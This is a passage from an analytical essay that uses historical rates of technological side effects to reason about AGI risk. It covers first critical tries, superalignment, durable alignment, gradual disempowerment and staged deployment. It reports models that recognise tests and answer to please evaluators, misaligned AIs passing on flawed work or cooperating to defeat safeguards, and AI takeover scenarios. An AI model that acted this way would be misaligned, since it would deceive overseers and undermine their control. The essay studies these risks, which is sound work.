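| AI flaw-finding: backlog and faster attacks | Probably not met | Disputed | Scanning service for maintainers after six months, backlog still growing |

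If disputed cases count as half, the rate is 25 per cent at the strict threshold and 50 per cent at the lenient one. With only three cases, the 95 per cent intervals are 1 to 71 per cent and 9 to 91 per cent, so these rates are almost useless. They are probably also too high, because these fixes attracted attention when something had gone wrong.

The speed of the response is more informative. For the older fixes, the median time from warning to major response was about 20 years, while AI developers have reacted within days or months. One reason is that a company can replace a model on its own servers overnight, but nobody can remove CFCs from the stratosphere. Companies can't replace copies of a model that people have already downloaded, however. Their quick responses have also dealt better with single incidents than with the underlying causes.

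### How much weight the historical rate deserves

A single AI product with a defined purpose, such as an AI-designed drug or a flaw-finding tool, resembles earlier fixes closely enough that the historical rate is a sensible first guess. That rate is a 20 to 55 per cent chance of a problem at least a tenth as large as the benefit. The much lower rates for medicines are a better guide for an AI-designed drug that has to pass the same tests as other new medicines.

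For AGI as a whole, the historical rate deserves little weight. Suppose we give equal weight to comparisons with single fixes, revolutions and a new species, and put the chance of a problem at least as large as the benefit at 12 per cent for single fixes and 42 per cent for revolutions. We have no usable data for a new species, so the average of the three could be anywhere from 18 to 51 per cent. The historical record still gives a reason to distrust any estimate near zero or 100 per cent.

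Direct evidence about AI can easily outweigh a starting estimate based on 16 cases. A 12 per cent chance is the same as odds of 3 to 22. A new finding that is four times as likely when AI creates a problem as large as the harm it removes as when it does not would raise the odds to 12 to 22, or 35 per cent. If the finding is only half as likely, the chance falls to 6 per cent.

There would be reason to raise the estimate if reward-seeking survives safety training in released models and grows from one generation to the next, or if the number of exploited flaws rises faster than the number of published ones. The estimate should fall if more attempts to reproduce the o3 result on other models fail, or if successful attacks decline once AI has searched most old code.

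Good behaviour in tests should count for less than it did with earlier technologies. A CFC molecule behaves the same whether or not a chemist is measuring it, but Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised they were being tested and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. A few good years should not count for much either, because farming produced more food from the start and CFCs looked harmless for decades.

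## Can alignment be solved once?

"Solving alignment once" can mean that developers will get only one attempt, that an aligned AI will then solve everything else, or that alignment, once achieved, will last. History can't show whether developers will get only one attempt, because humanity survived every past problem. It gives some reason to suspect that an aligned AI would still leave serious problems, and more reason to doubt that alignment would last without further work.

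### Only one attempt

In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". A critical try is one with an AI capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that people could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, but that a failure with an AI this dangerous would leave nobody to try again. He sets a low standard for success, writing that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment".

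Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes their claim that if anyone uses anything like current techniques to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

The older fixes give no reason to expect that people can solve alignment on the first attempt, because people corrected those fixes over decades by trying repeatedly, as with the successive replacements for CFCs. They are not direct evidence for Yudkowsky's view either. None of the mistakes could have killed everyone, so these cases don't show how often people succeed when they get only one attempt.

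Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, looks for closer parallels in space exploration. In November 1982, engineers sent a battery update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the lander's antenna, so it could no longer receive the remote updates that engineers relied on to correct mistakes. Engineers lost contact with another spacecraft, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely cause is that fuel vapour leaked into its pipes during 11 months in space, which tests on Earth had not reproduced.

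Yudkowsky thinks tests of AI have the same weakness. Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to take over, and such a system, if it reasons correctly, will know it can't. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

These examples show that expertise and careful testing can fall short, but Yudkowsky chose them because they failed, and Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before it did. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, gives the moon landing as a counterexample in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). People sometimes get complex things right the first time, usually by learning from similar attempts with less at stake. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, for instance, Apollo 10's crew flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the moon's surface. But one chosen success is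 no better a guide to how often first attempts work than Yudkowsky's two chosen failures. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded a company that aims to automate work, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on "lengthy parables and analogies" instead of evidence.

Yudkowsky and Carlsmith disagree mainly over how much developers can learn about strong systems from weak ones. Some models already behave differently when they recognise a test, which supports Yudkowsky. But researchers discovered this in models that could not take over the world, which supports Carlsmith's point that developers can learn from failures that aren't fatal.

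Carlsmith also questions whether there has to be a first critical try, which comes when AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. Governments and companies might stop any single AI from gaining this advantage if they spread power widely and improve their defences. Stopping a group of AIs from gaining it together would be harder, because people may need some powerful AIs to restrain others. Even AIs that never communicate could disempower people if many of them seized power at about the same time, perhaps during a war. If the attempts came months apart, people would have more time to contain each one.

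Yudkowsky replies that a plan to use AIs against each other also has to work the first time. He is right, but a plan can include several safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail only one time in 1,000. However, safeguards made of AIs would not be independent if the AIs could cooperate.

### The last invention

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We* notes that people often omit the rest of the sentence, which requires the machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's full claim therefore assumes that someone has already solved much of the alignment problem.

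OpenAI turned a similar idea into a research programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set out a plan to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to scale up its work. Other AI systems would help people judge work too difficult for them to check alone, and would search for bad behaviour. The team would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

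OpenAI promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had secured and set a four-year deadline. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview with one of the team's two leaders, describes the aim as using the automated researcher "to solve the rest of the problem". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. The team's end is better evidence about OpenAI's commitment than about whether the plan could work, and others still defend the idea. Carlsmith writes in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that his own picture of how to solve alignment emphasises "AI for AI safety".

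Technical fixes such as CFCs have often solved the problem they were meant to solve but caused harm elsewhere, which is a reason for caution. An automated researcher might likewise stop models from lying to their developers but cause another problem that nobody thought to mention, much as training on human feedback encouraged flattery.

The best reply is that an aligned AI, unlike an antibiotic or a crop, would be a general problem-solver. It could search for the side effects of its own proposals, warn people about them and suggest something better. This could have helped greatly with CFCs and the tube wells in Bangladesh, whose harms went unnoticed for decades. Even a moderately capable AI that tested the water for known poisons could have prevented much of the arsenic poisoning from the wells.

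This is a good reason to expect fewer side effects from an aligned AI than from older fixes. But ignorance was only part of the problem with those fixes. Leaded petrol, for example, stayed on sale for decades despite early warnings and affordable substitutes. More intelligence would not have helped much unless it also changed what companies and governments wanted. An AI that faithfully served a maker of leaded petrol might have helped it fight a ban.

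People would also need to trust the automated researcher before relying on its answers. OpenAI acknowledged that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", so it wanted to begin with a system at roughly human level. If that system were slightly misaligned, it could produce convincing but flawed work and pass its faults on to its successors.

An honest assistant might also report that it could not find a safe way to build anything more powerful. Carlsmith accepts this possibility in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), but notes that humans would hardly have done better on their own. The warning would still be valuable if developers were willing to stop.

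### Will alignment last?

Few people say outright that alignment, once achieved, will last forever, but the word "solve" suggests it. Carlsmith notes that it sounds strange to say that someone solved a problem and then failed on it later. Even so, by his definition, developers have solved alignment if they build superintelligent agents, can safely get the main benefits from them and have not lost control. They could still lose control of a more powerful system a few months later. He does not require "permanent safety", his term for the stricter standard of never losing control. He thinks that trying to guarantee it means trying to control the future too much.

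The main historical reason to doubt that alignment would last is that some past fixes stopped working. Penicillin is the same molecule as in 1945, but many bacteria have evolved resistance to it. AI systems also change, because developers keep replacing them with more capable ones. *AGI Ruin* warns that problems in a more intelligent system "may recur after being suppressed by a first patch". For example, a method that keeps a model honest when it can't fool its supervisors may not work on a model that can fool them.

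*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a critique of Yudkowsky's essay, is more hopeful. It argues that a method used on GPT-3 does not have to work on GPT-5.4, because developers only need to manage each small step from one model to the next. One reader replied that this approach fails once a model can work against its developers, since even a small gain in ability might then let it defeat their safeguards before they could update them. Another thought the case for trusting Anthropic's models was already weakening, because the company's tests depend on the models being unable to hide misbehaviour.

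Small steps are enough only if the risk falls quickly from one to the next. If every new generation of AI had a 1 per cent chance of a fatal failure, the chance of getting through 50 generations would be about 61 per cent. If the risk began at 1 per cent and halved with each generation, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent, however many generations followed. How quickly the risk falls depends on whether safety research keeps up with the models' growing abilities.

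Some fixes last. Health workers eliminated the smallpox virus from the wild, which left nothing to adapt, and the disease has not returned. The equivalent for AI would be ensuring that nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence. One company's success would not be enough, because it would not align anyone else's systems. Yudkowsky thinks the first aligned system would have to stop others from building one through some drastic act, because he expects five other groups to be able to build a dangerous AI within two years of the first.

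Even smallpox could come back if someone made the virus in a laboratory, so its eradication still depends on people's restraint. An AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a rival would itself be dangerous. Carlsmith calls some ways of making the situation stable, such as a lot of top-down control, "quite scary in their own right".

### When every AI does as it is told

Some problems would remain even if every AI did exactly what its users wanted. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army, and the AI invades another country as the dictator intended. The AI has not gone rogue, so alignment has not failed in Carlsmith's sense. Obedient AI could make such a ruler more secure, because human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders.

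*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without a dictator or a rebellious AI. Economies and governments serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. The paper suggests that these institutions' need for people's work may matter even more. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP.

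If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that didn't. Most people would then earn less, and companies would have less reason to make what they wanted. Governments could tax AI profits instead of wages, which would make them less dependent on their citizens, as some oil-rich states are today. With AI police and soldiers, they would also have less to fear from protests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even while each AI "successfully follows the local specification of its goals", and conclude that aligning individual systems is not enough.

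Punjab's groundwater is a useful comparison for alignment. Each farmer's pump already works as its owner intends, so giving farmers better control of their pumps would not stop the water running out. The farmers need an agreement or a change in prices.

An obvious fix for lost wages is for the government to share out the profits from AI, but people would then depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because solving the economic problem makes it more important, and perhaps harder, to keep the government accountable. Older fixes also created dependence, but here citizens would depend on a government that could use the payments to control them.

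Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this account is too smooth, because in it every reaction worsens the loss of influence and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise and resist, possibly long before AI is very advanced, because they respond to what they believe is coming. Resistance could slow or reverse the loss of influence, but it could also cause serious conflict.

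History supports both sides, since governments acted in time on CFCs but not on leaded petrol. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did. They do not estimate how likely any of this is. Jedlička's objection makes a steady, unopposed decline less likely, but does not show that the opposition would win.

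An aligned general AI could help people negotiate agreements and notice when they were losing influence. But it would also help a company beat its competitors or a government gain power over its citizens. It is therefore a much better answer to problems that nobody wants, such as arsenic in wells, than to problems that some people profit from. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI and strengthening democratic control, but admit that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan".

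### How long would a chain of fixes be?

Suppose that alignment works well enough for people to survive, and that AI helps them fix each new problem. A fix creates one comparable problem with probability p. The fix for that problem can create another, and so on, as happened with refrigerants. The expected number of further problems is:

p + p² + p³ + … = p ÷ (1 − p)

If p is 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 and so on, which adds up to 0.25, so 100 original fixes would lead to about 25 further problems. The table applies the formula to the rates estimated from the 16 historical fixes.

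| Rate used for p | Expected further problems | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, low end (5%) | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| Strict threshold, middle estimate (12%) | 0.14 | 0.2% |
| Strict threshold, high end (25%) | 0.33 | 1.6% |
| Lenient threshold, low end (20%) | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| Lenient threshold, middle estimate (35%) | 0.54 | 4.3% |
| Lenient threshold, high end (55%) | 1.22 | 17% |

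On these numbers, long chains are unlikely, so the fact that solutions can create problems is no reason to give up on solutions. But the formula depends on several assumptions that could easily be wrong for advanced AI.

One assumption is that each fix creates at most one problem. Fossil fuels caused both smog and global warming, so a fix can create more than one serious problem. If each problem is fixed in turn and each fix creates an average of 0.9 comparable problems, the expected total is 9 new problems. If the average is one or more, the expected total has no limit.

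The formula also gives the number of problems but not their size. If p is 0.2 but every new problem is five times as large as the last, the expected harm at each step equals the original harm, and the total grows without limit. Chains are reassuring only if the problems usually stay the same size or shrink. People may also take decades to fix each problem, so an AI that creates problems quickly could leave them with several at once.

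The most important assumption is that people survive every problem. Suppose p is 0.2 and one in ten of the new problems kills everyone. The chance that the chain ends this way is:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.024

That is about one chance in 41. Yet the expected number of further problems falls slightly, to 0.24, because no more problems can follow one that kills everyone. The historical rates cannot show how likely such a problem is, since none of the older fixes has produced one.

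## How should plans for the world after AGI use these rates?

Planners should expect some of AGI's greatest successes to cause serious new problems, possibly several at once. They can't tell from the historical rates which successes those will be. The rates are more useful for deciding how much to spend on monitoring and spare capacity, and are little help in deciding whether to build AGI.

### Several futures instead of one forecast

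Scenario planning means describing several self-consistent futures and checking how a decision made today would turn out in each. A city choosing a site for a hospital might imagine one future in which the river often floods and another in which most young people move away. A site on high ground near the railway might work tolerably in both. The technology publisher O'Reilly calls such choices "robust strategies". By contrast, *AI 2027*, a story about AI with a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, is an attempt at accurate prediction.

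The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures. In "Augmented Growth", AI can do most of what a remote worker does by 2030, the economy booms and safety standards mostly hold. But many workers lose mental skills, depend entirely on AI and struggle when it fails. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and people approve recommendations they barely understand. This gives a misaligned system more freedom to pursue its own goals.

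Nearly all the problems in these futures come from people using or misusing AI, rather than from side effects of what AI invents. New medicines and materials appear mainly as benefits. A similar exercise in 1930 might have described a world full of cheap refrigerators without mentioning damage to the ozone layer. The scenarios also leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can use them to test policies. Their harms are not forecasts of what will happen once people respond.

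*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five scenarios with two endings each. One ending contains a chain of fixes, although its AI falls short of AGI. European governments value freely downloadable models because public services can use them without exposing sensitive data. A company adds safeguards to a powerful new model of this kind, but researchers break them and hackers use the model to attack small businesses, which then have to buy protection from AI companies.

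*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, concentrates on which countries gain power, but one of its eight scenarios includes a response to a new problem. In "The Corked Bottle", as geopolitic.ro (2025) describes it, the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale malfunction.

### A century of change in a decade

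MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, while AI's capacity for such work is growing hundreds of times faster. Once AI can do as much research as all human researchers together, its growth will therefore dominate the total. To estimate the effect, they use a formula from economics:

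growth rate of technology = a × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. Doubling the research effort speeds up progress by only 68 per cent, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the level of technology makes further progress about five times slower for the same effort, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

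With this formula, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year, which is enough for over 300 years of progress.

The formula treats thinking as the only input, but research also needs laboratories and experiments, and some experiments can't start until others finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would design better experiments, replace some with simulations and make rapid progress in fields that need few of them. They still consider a century of progress in a decade more likely than not. But in a footnote, they try a version of the formula in which extra researchers gradually run out of work they can do in parallel. Technology then grows by 19.6 per cent a year, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.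 That is not far above the 15 per cent that would count as a tenfold acceleration, and they concede that in this version the case "no longer seems clear".

AI itself has improved faster than the trend they described. In early 2025, the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every seven months. The Government Office for Science reports that for software tasks, it rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling roughly every three months. This makes abundant AI research more likely to arrive soon, but it doesn't shorten drug trials.

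MacAskill and Moorhouse list the challenges that such a decade could bring, including AI takeover, new weapons, dictators with loyal robot armies, the rights of digital minds and a race to claim resources in space. Some would follow directly from success. A missile defence that worked would protect a country from nuclear attack, but that country could then strike first without fearing retaliation, and its rivals might attack before it finished building the system. Fusion power could replace fossil fuels, but if it ever produced half as much energy as Earth receives from the sun, roughly 5,000 times what people use now, the heat alone would warm the planet by about 25°C.

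They agree that people can leave some problems to later AI. Searching for new drugs by hand, for instance, will matter little if AI can soon do it much faster. People need to prepare now if a problem will arrive before AI can help with it, or if the best chance to prevent it will disappear before then. A small group might seize power with moderately capable AI, and would then control the more powerful AI that could have stopped it. Two rival countries might agree to share the benefits of AGI while neither knows which of them will build it first, but the winner would have little reason to agree afterwards.

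The same test applies to side effects. A later AI could design a substitute for a harmful chemical, but it could not go back and measure what was in people's blood before the chemical went on sale. Those measurements are cheap to collect and have to be taken before sales begin.

### Ten fixes at once

Suppose AI produces ten major fixes, each with a 20 per cent chance of creating a comparable problem. If the chances are independent, the probability that none creates one is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If each fix has a 5 per cent chance instead, that probability is about 60 per cent.

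| Chance for each fix | Expected problems from ten fixes | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (strict threshold, low end) | 0.5 | 60% |
| 12% (strict threshold, middle) | 1.2 | 28% |
| 20% (lenient threshold, low end) | 2 | 11% |
| 35% (lenient threshold, middle) | 3.5 | 1% |

A plan that needs all ten fixes to work without creating new problems is therefore a poor one, even though each fix may be a good bet. The fixes could still leave people far better off, since many of the new problems might be only a tenth as large as the old ones.

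The chances would probably not be independent. If the same AI designed and checked all ten fixes, it might overlook the same kind of harm in each. Suppose there is a one in four chance of such a blind spot, and that each fix has a 50 per cent chance of creating a problem if the blind spot exists and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance of no problems is 26 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if the fixes were independent, and the chance of five or more is 16 per cent, compared with 3 per cent. Having a differently built AI check the designs would help, as long as it did not share the blind spot.

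### Faster problems and slower repairs

If the 16 fixes on the two lists of great achievements had arrived evenly over a century, the middle estimate of 35 per cent would mean a new problem about every 18 years. Governments and companies typically took about 20 years to respond to a warning, so on average about one such problem would have been awaiting a response. In a compressed century, with the same fixes arriving over a decade, a new problem would appear about every 21 months. If governments and companies still took 20 years to respond, they would not have dealt with any of these problems by the end of the decade. To keep the backlog at about one, they would have to respond within two years.

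AI could make some of the work much faster, for instance by comparing records from thousands of hospitals or designing substitutes. But arsenic takes years to cause cancer, so the first year's records would not show the danger. AI might still predict such dangers from how a chemical affects cells. CFC-12 already in the air would stay there for over a century even if AI found a perfect replacement.

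Political procedures can also limit how quickly governments act. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they must give 15 days' notice of such meetings. AI could draft the paperwork in minutes, but that wouldn't change the notice rule. Some delays are useful, though. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Soviet missiles in Cuba, thought the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

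### A world without most infectious disease

Suppose that by 2035 AI-designed medicines have ended most infectious disease. Nearly everyone takes a cheap preventive pill, other drugs cure those who still fall ill, and these medicines together prevent 8 million deaths a year. A new problem would meet the lenient threshold if it killed 800,000 people a year.

The most obvious danger is that a fix stops working. If AI had designed several drugs to attack the same part of a microbe, one mutation could defeat them all. Laboratories would first notice resistance as a slow rise in the dose needed to stop microbes growing. Governments could prepare by funding those laboratories now and holding back some drugs that work in a different way. As with antibiotics, most of the resulting deaths would come from the old diseases returning.

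A side effect could be much harder to see. If 8 billion people took the pill and it killed one in 10,000 of them each year, 800,000 people would die from it annually. In a two-year trial that gave the pill to 15,000 people, it would cause about three extra deaths, too few to notice among the roughly 200 deaths expected in a group that size. Among 100 million users it would cause 10,000 deaths a year, which doctors might well detect if many came from the same rare disease. The best preparation is to introduce the pill in different regions at different times, chosen at random where possible, and compare the regions' death rates.

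Dependence would grow unnoticed as hospitals closed isolation wards, parents stopped vaccinating their children and young doctors never saw a case of measles. A long breakdown at the few factories making the pill could then kill people who would have been safe in 2026. Early signs would include falling vaccination rates and fewer manufacturers. Health services could store a year's supply, pay a second manufacturer to stay in business and hold regular drills without the pill or AI diagnosis.

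Small outbreaks also leave survivors with some immunity, so a world without them would have less. A microbe that escaped the medicines, or was designed to, could then spread much further. Disasters could therefore become rarer but larger. One epidemic every 100 years that killed 80 million people would average 800,000 deaths a year, but for decades the record would probably look perfect. Early signs would include falling antibody levels in blood samples and small outbreaks that spread further than expected. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, tracking new pathogens and installing far-ultraviolet lamps indoors, all of which would work against microbes that no medicine can stop.

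### Precautions and the cost of delay

Holding back these medicines for one year would lead to 8 million deaths. Delaying most successful fixes does a lot of harm. If the Green Revolution had come ten years later, for example, average incomes in the developing world might have been 17 per cent lower in 2010.

Delay can still be worthwhile if the possible problem is large enough. Suppose there is a 12 per cent chance that the medicines will cause as many deaths as they prevent, and that the problem would last 20 years. The expected toll is 0.12 × 8 million × 20, or about 19 million deaths. A year of extra testing would then save more lives than it loses if it has more than a 42 per cent chance of catching the problem in time. For a 35 per cent chance of a problem a tenth as large, the expected toll is 5.6 million deaths, which is less than the 8 million from a year's delay, so even a perfect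 test would not be worthwhile. A one-year test also cannot directly detect a cancer that takes 15 years to develop.

Staged release is usually better than making everyone wait. If the tenth of the population at greatest risk accounts for half the deaths, giving them the medicines a year before everyone else halves the deaths that a year's delay would cause. A mistake would also affect only a tenth as many people, and doctors would learn from the early users. Monitoring and spare capacity cost money but don't delay anyone's treatment, though governments are tempted to cut them after several years without problems.

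Reversibility matters most when two fixes would do about the same amount of good. A vaccine designed to spread from person to person couldn't be recalled once it was released, whereas people can stop taking a pill. But the oral polio vaccine, which does spread this way to some extent, did far more good than harm, so irreversibility is a reason to test a fix more rather than ban it.

AI companies face a similar choice between monitoring and delay. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Part of the plan is to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to leading AI companies, with offices, badges and laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this. Such access is a relatively small burden, so it makes sense at almost any rate of new problems.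 The slowdown itself could postpone enormous benefits, and the strongest argument for it is the risk of a catastrophe that the historical rates can't measure. "If–then" commitments, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss, are a compromise. A company agrees in advance to take certain precautions if tests find a dangerous ability, and until then it has to do little beyond the testing.

### Handing decisions to AI

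In November 2026 a public argument began over whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make important decisions for them. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand over authority to such systems. Supporters of this view give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that if the evidence shows they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said that people should have agency over the future.

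Amodei had said in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. But *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

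Much of this dispute is about dependence. The case for self-driving cars rests on how AI compares with people on an average day, but dependence causes harm when the system fails. If self-driving cars prevented a million deaths a year, they would be well worth having even if most people forgot how to drive, as long as the cars stopped safely when something went wrong. A hospital that let AI choose every dose would need staff who could take over within minutes. A government that had handed its powers to AI might be unable to take them back, because the people who wanted to would no longer control the police, the courts or the budget.

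Amodei's distinction is therefore useful, but many separate tasks, such as ranking hospital patients, setting electricity prices and drafting laws, can add up to something close to government. In the Government Office for Science's "Transformation Economy" scenario, people still approve the big decisions but override AI less and less, and so gradually lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process of gradual disempowerment. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science well enough to know what is happening.

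People should overrule AI less often as it improves, so a drop in overrides doesn't necessarily mean they have stopped checking its work. A better test is to slip deliberate errors into its recommendations, with safeguards to stop anyone acting on them, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch few, their approval is a formality. Organisations could also occasionally switch the system off for a day to see whether staff can still do the work.

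Keeping people capable of taking over means they will sometimes make worse decisions than the AI would have made. In driving, those decisions may soon do too much harm to justify it. In making laws or commanding an army, it is probably still worthwhile, because a mistake there could leave people unable to correct the next one. According to Mills, Amodei holds a similar view and expects that people will often want to keep control even where AI would decide better.
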